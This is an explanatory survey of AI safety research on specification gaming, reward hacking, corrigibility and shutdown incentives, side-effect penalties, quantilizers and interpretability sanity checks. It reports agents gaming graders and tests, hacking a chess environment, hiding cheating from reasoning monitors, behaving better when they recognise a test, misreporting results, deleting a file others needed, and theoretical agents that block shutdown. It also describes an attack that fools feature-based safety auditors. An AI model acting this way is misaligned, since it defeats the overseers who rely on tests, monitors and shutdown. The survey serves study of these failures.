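Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gathered cases like this from several lists into one, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer had in mind. The list includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. In one entry, a circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In another, a robot that learned from people's ratings of its videos put its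 hand between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The raters were supposed to recognise this failure but missed it, which is also how the human simulator in the diamond example gets through training.

Each entry in the list of failed objectives shows that a failure is possible, but the list can't show how often objectives fail because nobody keeps a matching list of those that worked. A 2022 study by Pan and colleagues comes closer to measuring frequency. They built imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five, though they had chosen the proxies with reward hacking in mind. In some settings, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so a designer who stopped testing early would have missed the problem.

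Economists already knew the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. The law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms. The first is regressional, as when an employer who hires the applicant with the best test score selects partly for luck on the day. The second is extremal, as with the boat's score, which tracked racing skill among people who raced but not in behaviour that none of them had tried. The third is causal, as when a university rejects its best applicants to look selective, which changes the measure without changing the quality it used to indicate. The fourth is adversarial, in which somebody with other aims manipulates the measure on purpose.

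### Why nearly every proxy can be exploited

The definition of a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* covers any set of policies, not only choices of which rooms to clean. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

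J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The robot that could clean the study and the kitchen met this condition only once it could randomise. Randomising has the same effect in general, unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions weight these frequencies differently in a way that affects the ranking, some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can always make that change. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each set leaves room for small adjustments.

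According to a second theorem in the paper, any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. As first published, the theorem required only that the list contain two policies that behave differently, but a list of exactly two such policies is a counterexample. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with that ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverses it, which makes it hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states a corrected theorem, which requires that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. For these agents, restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee an exception.

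Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some behaviour scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would be an example, but training is unlikely to produce that behaviour. Comparing fewer policies can give a weaker but usable guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. An agent that switches from the reference policy to the other because it scores higher on the repaired reward does not end up worse on the true reward. The result doesn't cover policies the agent passes through between the two.

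If a proxy cannot be safe against every policy, a designer can try to penalise the agent for the damage it does, limit how hard it optimises, or ensure that people can stop it. Researchers tried all three approaches and looked for counterexamples to them.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

Nate Soares and three colleagues set out the shutdown problem in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". They wanted an agent that pursues its normal goal, shuts down when people press a button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. Any successors it builds should also shut down when people press the button.

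The obvious design gives the agent one reward if nobody presses the shutdown button and another if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 1. The agent has a reason to block the button. If the designer raises the shutdown reward to 20, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by adding a compensating reward. The agent gets 1 point for shutting down plus the 9 points it would otherwise have lost, so it gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it.

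The repaired agent behaves as though the button will never be pressed. If maintaining the wire from the button costs 0.1 points, it lets the wire rot, since 10 is better than 9.9. It also has no reason to give its successors a button. The agent can also exploit the way the designer calculates the compensation. Suppose its project is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0, and the compensation raises the shutdown reward to the project's average value across the cases where nobody presses the button. If the agent arranges for people to press the button exactly when the project fails, that average becomes 20. The agent then collects 20 whether or not the project fails, although the project is no better than before. Soares and his colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions.

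Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in "The Off-Switch Game", in which the agent doesn't know what people want and treats the off switch as a source of information. A robot considers a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Whatever the probabilities, a robot that expects the person to choose correctly does at least as well by waiting as by acting at once or switching itself off.

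In 2018 Ryan Carey showed by counterexample that this is not enough. In his cases, programmers make a mistake in the list of values that the robot considers possible. Suppose the list in the example above contains +10 and +2, but the true value is −8. The robot is certain that the plan is good, so it learns nothing when the person reaches for the switch. If waiting has any downside, or the person might press the switch by accident, the robot goes ahead. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the incentive to wait is never negative, and here it is zero. But the case refutes the broader claim that uncertainty about human wishes keeps an AI system under control. Carey argued that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on an entire set of beliefs being correct.

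A later paper, "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", found a failure that can occur without a programming error. Suppose a plan is worth either +10 or −12 to a person, and only the robot can tell which. The person expects −1 on average, so she would switch the robot off. When the robot knows that the plan is good, it serves her goals better by not giving her the chance to switch it off. So even a robot that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may prevent that person from switching it off.

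In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why the 2015 shutdown problem is so hard. Agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One reason is that an agent able to rank any two outcomes is almost never exactly indifferent between them. If it values running on with 10 points exactly as much as being shut down, it will prefer running on with 10.1 points to being shut down. A patient agent will also give up more now to avoid shutdown, because it cares about the distant future and so has more to lose.

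A builder can learn from such theorems which condition to give up. Thornley gave up the condition that the agent can rank everything. Under his proposal, the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference remains when one run becomes slightly better.

Suppose an agent has an even chance of being shut down early with 3 coins or running to the end with 10. It can pay one coin to block the shutdown button, which cuts the chance of early shutdown to 1 per cent. An agent that maximises its average number of coins blocks the button, because that raises the average from 6.5 to 8.93. Thornley's agent instead compares 3 coins with 2 if it is shut down early, and 10 with 9 if it runs to the end. Blocking is worse in both comparisons, so it leaves the button alone.

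With four colleagues, Thornley also trained simple agents on small grids to behave this way. The reward for coins shrank whenever an agent kept choosing the same run length, and the agents learned to vary the length at random while collecting coins efficiently. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by making bargains with itself, and that these bargains will fill the gaps. Sami Petersen answered with a choice rule that keeps the gaps and never leaves the agent with an option worse than one it could have had. Thornley's repair is the only one in this sequence that addresses the agent that lets its wire rot and still pursues its goal, but agents trained on small grids are very different from a language model with an internet connection.

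### Penalties for side effects

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, then another for scratching the floor, but the list would never end. Researchers therefore looked for one general penalty on changing the world. Such a penalty needs a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference.

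The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues, who developed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018, tested this baseline on a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start removes this incentive. Krakovna and colleagues then put a vase on the belt and rewarded the agent for rescuing it before it fell off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counted as a side effect. The agent could take the vase off, collect the reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

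The next baseline is recalculated at every step as what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. After the rescue, the vase is safe even if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Measuring the difference took another repair. If the penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking ten, and an agent that has broken one may as well break the rest. Relative reachability considers every possible state and counts how many the agent can no longer reach. With two vases, each either whole or broken, there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 2/4. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. (The full version also counts states that have become slower to reach.)

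Alex Turner and colleagues found the next breaking case in the off switch. An agent that disables its off switch can reach more states than before, and relative reachability counts only losses, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. Their replacement, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how well it could pursue each of them. The penalty at each step is

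Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value makes gaining ability as costly as losing it. Turner's agent left the off switch alone in the gridworld that had defeated relative reachability. The auxiliary goals could even be random. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues showed that a single randomly generated goal reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger environment of patterns that grow and die by simple rules, while the agents still completed their tasks.

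Two breaking cases remain. Armstrong pointed out that the penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve. The agent can therefore build a powerful helper that does the work and holds the agent's own abilities at the level they would have had anyway. The penalty stays near zero whatever the helper does. The other case comes from the repaired baseline. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. The repair that stopped the agent from putting the rescued vase back also stopped it from preventing damage caused by its own actions. We want the agent to offset the effect of opening the door but not the effect of rescuing the vase. That distinction depends on the purpose of the task, which a general penalty was supposed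 to make unnecessary to specify.

### Quantilizers

Each of those penalties handled the case that prompted it, but none limits the harm an agent can do by a route nobody has tested. Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer does limit that harm, by restricting how hard the agent optimises.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that a person might come up with for the task. It ranks the plans by the proxy objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

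expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely plans is a disaster, so the base harm is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores. If the disastrous plan is among them, it has a one in ten chance of being chosen, which equals the limit of 0.1. If it has the highest proxy score, an ordinary maximiser would pick it every time.

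The argument holds even if the proxy can be hacked and nobody has foreseen the disaster. Taylor also showed that no method offering this protection against every possible harm achieves a higher expected score.

The bound is uninformative, however, when the base harm is too high. If the base harm is 0.02, the same q gives a limit of 2, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound also applies to only one draw. An agent that makes 100 separate decisions, each with an independent one in ten chance of disaster, is almost certain to cause at least one. The designer can apply the method to whole sequences of decisions instead, but good sequences may then be too rare to find. If one plan in a million solves the problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. The designer also needs a base distribution whose harm is low. A model that imitates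 people might not provide one if it imitates them badly in rare situations.

### Cheating by language-model agents

The boat-racing agent arguably had no way of knowing what the race was for, but a language model can read an instruction not to cheat. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won normally but hacked the game environment in 88 per cent of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36 per cent of 123 runs. These runs refute the claim that such a model will play fairly when told only to win, but they don't show what it would do if explicitly told not to cheat.

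*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. To confirm this, language models that did not know the experimental condition read the flagged code.

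Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone, and 94 per cent when it could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When the record held only honest work, it cheated 4 per cent of the time. Much of the effect came from the grading. Of 68 single agents that read one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without any example to copy. When team agents had an empty record and were not shown that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

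The agents may have copied their teammate's cheat because they took its acceptance as permission, but the cheat also gave them working code for a test that honest code couldn't pass. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by changing only whether the record labelled the cheat as accepted or rejected. Agents copied it much more often when it was labelled as accepted, but most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected, so permission cannot be the whole explanation.

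As a result, several natural fixes were disappointing. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it contained an accepted one. In teams with one cheater whose code carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test this.

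The cheating carried over to new work less reliably. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

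Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the set-up.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. In total, 14 per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. About a quarter reported the cheating, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it.

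A developer might also try to train the cheating away by penalising it wherever it appears. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning, then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. Under heavy optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google later did something similar by accident when it applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, as Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

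Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the solution features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

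In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, that reasoning included mentions of hacks about as often as before. Some evidence therefore supports leaving the reasoning out of the reward as a repair. This does not reduce the cheating, but the designer can still recognise it.

Some newer models cheat less in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports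 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even at 0.8 per cent, an agent that handled 1,000 such tasks a day would cheat about eight times daily.

A low rate may also mean that the model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice ran Anthropic's models in environments with a planted opportunity to cheat. Across all environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although the two had tied on Gray Swan's test. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53. Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental flaws in the grader of an ordinary coding task. peralice spent only a couple of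 days on the work and calls the results very tentative.

Testers like planted opportunities because a program can detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds them into coding tasks for this reason and uses them to study whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits it doesn't describe. But if models learn to recognise planted opportunities, testers will have to go back to reading what the agents did. When peralice did this, some apparent grader mistakes turned out to be cases where Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

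## Testing an interpretability claim against baselines

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so developers also want evidence from inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to supply it. They typically claim that some part of a network represents something, such as the sentiment of a film review, or computes something, such as whether to carry a one in an addition. A part represents the sentiment if someone could work it out from the numbers in that part, even if the network never uses them. If the network computes with those numbers, changing them should change its output in the way the interpretation predicts.

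A breaker can run a baseline comparison, for example on an untrained network. They can also look for a rival explanation that scores just as well, or for an input or intervention on which the original explanation fails.

### Saliency maps and noise

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, kept outlining the object in the picture even after the network could no longer recognise it. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. This result refuted the claim that guided backpropagation maps show what a classifier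 has learned, and the test did not require knowing what a correct map looks like.

A map that ignores the weights is certainly wrong, so a check like this can rule out some methods. It can also rank methods by giving higher scores to maps that change more, but Alexander Binder and colleagues found a counterexample to that use in 2023. A map of random pixels scores very well because noise looks different every time, yet it contains no information about the classifier. Binder's group also found that the check can penalise good methods. If only the top layers are randomised, lower channels that were strongly active remain so and probably still influence the output, so an accurate map should stay partly the same.

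### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to split a layer's activity into cleaner features by approximating its activation vector x as

x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, and nearly all the zⱼ are zero. An encoder calculates the strengths and a decoder holds the directions. Researchers then have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. They score the description by how well it predicts which other texts activate the feature.

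In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high automated interpretability score depends on training. They fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so the network received no consistent information about the text. They scored 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores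 do separate trained from random networks with a single layer.

A random network still gives every word its own vector, so a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to find and describe. The description is correct, but it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to more words in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. Sparse autoencoders may therefore capture something learned in training, but a high description score is no evidence that they do.

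Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They fitted autoencoders with 73,728 features to activations from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, the pattern that triggered each feature was random and fixed. In the least restrictive, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On a test of feature descriptions, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak, the baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

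The editing result comes from the mildest baseline, which still leaves room for learning. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting position. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space are almost perpendicular, so a direction that turns that far towards a learned direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The stricter baselines did worse, scoring about 0.6 for editing and explaining about 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a trained autoencoder. Completely random directions matched trained ones only when the task was to pick out a concept such as sentiment with a single feature. Both scored 0.70 in one setting, because with so many features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

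The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and configured the autoencoders with both numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, and another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200. This test is more useful to someone building autoencoders than the frozen baselines, because it identifies a better design that the usual reconstruction score would not have revealed.

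### The subspace illusion

An intervention seems to offer firmer evidence than a description. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, copies some of its internal values into a run on another input, and sees whether the output changes accordingly. The researcher can also patch a single direction v, a weighted combination of many neurons. If h is the original activation vector and h′ is the one from the other input, the patched vector is

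h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where v has length one. A method called distributed alignment search learns a direction whose patch changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network how this can mislead. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. It therefore just copies its input, and the information travels through the third value. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

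| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The halfway direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first hidden value, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two values, adding 2 to each. The second value is now 2, which no input can produce, and this adds 4 to the output. The patch works perfectly, but it uses a pathway that is never active when the network runs normally.

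Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. One sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model needs information about which of the two names came first. The researchers trained one direction to carry this information in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

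A direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to, passed the same test. Patching it cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the next block cannot read barely changed this effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Patching with the second piece alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the one direction it should accept.

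This counterexample depends on the length of the second piece, which is about 0.45, although the patching formula needs a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the pieces, and they expected this to make the loss larger. In fact, patching with the rescaled piece gives exactly 5, so the third value passes the test after all. But the illusory direction also gives 5, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, and both directions reduce to that combination once the ineffective part is removed. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, although it can in a layer with hundreds of outputs.

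The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent, though the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their patches changed the answer 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups therefore agree about where the information is, but not about whether a weak effect elsewhere should be called an illusion.

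### Parasite features

The illusory direction in GPT-2 relied on a pathway that is normally inactive. A patch can also connect two directions that a network does use, but for unrelated purposes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model may well have one direction that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and another that makes the next verb plural when activations shift along it. A patch along a direction between the two picks up the difference in gender and turns part of it into a shift along the plural direction.

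The usual form of distributed alignment search only rotates the activation space, and had a modest effect here. When Sutter and colleagues also allowed it to stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, it found a direction in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model that gave strong control over the verb. By the usual standard, the model implements a rule it cannot have learned. A successful patch is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a feature, even when the search considers only linear maps.

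Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so the researchers also tested a plausible feature. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the need to carry a one. If so, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible search found a direction that did this. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that contained it, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. They could also use the same carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the deletion, and Llama may well represent the carry somewhere else, but the successful patch alone is not evidence that it does.

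For comparison, the researchers looked at the real English rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. For this rule, the inputs already lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb. In the parasitic cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the two-dimensional plane and the outputs differed along the other. Researchers can make this plot for any patch of this kind without relying on finding a part of the direction that has no effect.

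### Dead salmons and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. The standard analysis found apparent responses to the emotions in parts of the scan because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

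The paper tests probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. Probes could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an early language model, far more accurately than guessing. The experiment then repeats the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

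If none of 100 random copies matches the trained BERT network, p is about 0.01. No layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from the random copies for sentiment, and only the middle layers were for parts of speech. A random network still gives "dreadful" and "delightful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which of them occurs in bad reviews. Sentiment is therefore present in BERT's activations, but the probes don't show that training put it there.

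A random baseline would not solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Suppose a network copies a positive input x into two units, A and B, and outputs the larger value. If we set B to zero, the output is still x, which supports the explanation that the network copies A. But setting A to zero supports the explanation that it copies B. The explanations are equally simple, and repeating the experiment on more inputs will not separate them. Setting A to 1 and B to 5 gives an output of 5, which refutes the first explanation, and swapping the values refutes the second. Redundant pathways are common in large networks, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations. In small networks where researchers could check every candidate, they found many incompatible explanations,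 even when the weights were random.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If one explanation has the lowest error, the researcher reports it, together with how much it varies with the random seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis. If several tie, the researcher reports all of them. In the example, the two explanations tie when the questions are only about silencing one unit, and the tie disappears when they include setting the units to different values.

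Some researchers think that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the goal of interpretability is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they too need evidence that distinguishes this algorithm from the alternatives. Others care only whether an explanation is useful, but a test of usefulness can also let through spurious explanations if it has no baseline. The paper exempts exploratory work from baseline testing because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. The tests require little extra work, since 20 random copies of the network are enough for p to fall below 0.05, and researchers can shuffle labels or rotate activations without retraining anything. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers would see the choice. The proposal also doesn't settle which questions about large models have a single answer.

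### Scoring circuits with a known answer

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Many researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. They score a circuit's faithfulness by replacing every signal outside it and measuring how close the output stays to the original. Automated methods search for circuits with high scores, so a faulty score would lead them to the wrong circuits.

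Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They used ten small networks with known mechanisms from the InterpBench collection, and four language-model tasks for which people had worked out circuits by hand. They made rival circuits by swapping some of the known components for others. They counted a circuit as better if it performed better on new prompts, which for most tasks meant giving the full network's answer more often.

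When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task. A coin toss would be wrong about half the time. Replacing the signals with zeros gave much worse results. On a task about completing a range of years, the score was wrong 53.4 per cent of the time, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher performed 25.5 percentage points worse on average. On one InterpBench task, it ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and those altered circuits performed 61 points worse on average.

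Geng and colleagues think this happens because the remaining components receive inputs that they would never get in normal use, and circuits that cope well with those inputs score higher. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong preferences, but they had selected those cases, so the figure supports the explanation without showing how much of the problem it accounts for. Their measure of the better circuit also replaces signals with ones from other prompts, which favours scores based on that kind of replacement. Still, the known InterpBench mechanisms score between 97 and 100 per cent on this measure, so it does rate correct circuits highly. Circuits found by four automated methods had the same problem, with wrong preferences in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of comparisons even when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

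### Repairs and survivors

Most of these counterexamples led to a better test but not a better method of interpretation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to improve the method too. They started with an attack on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a block of the network instead of reconstructing its activity. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its strongest features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor relying on the features would have let the request through.

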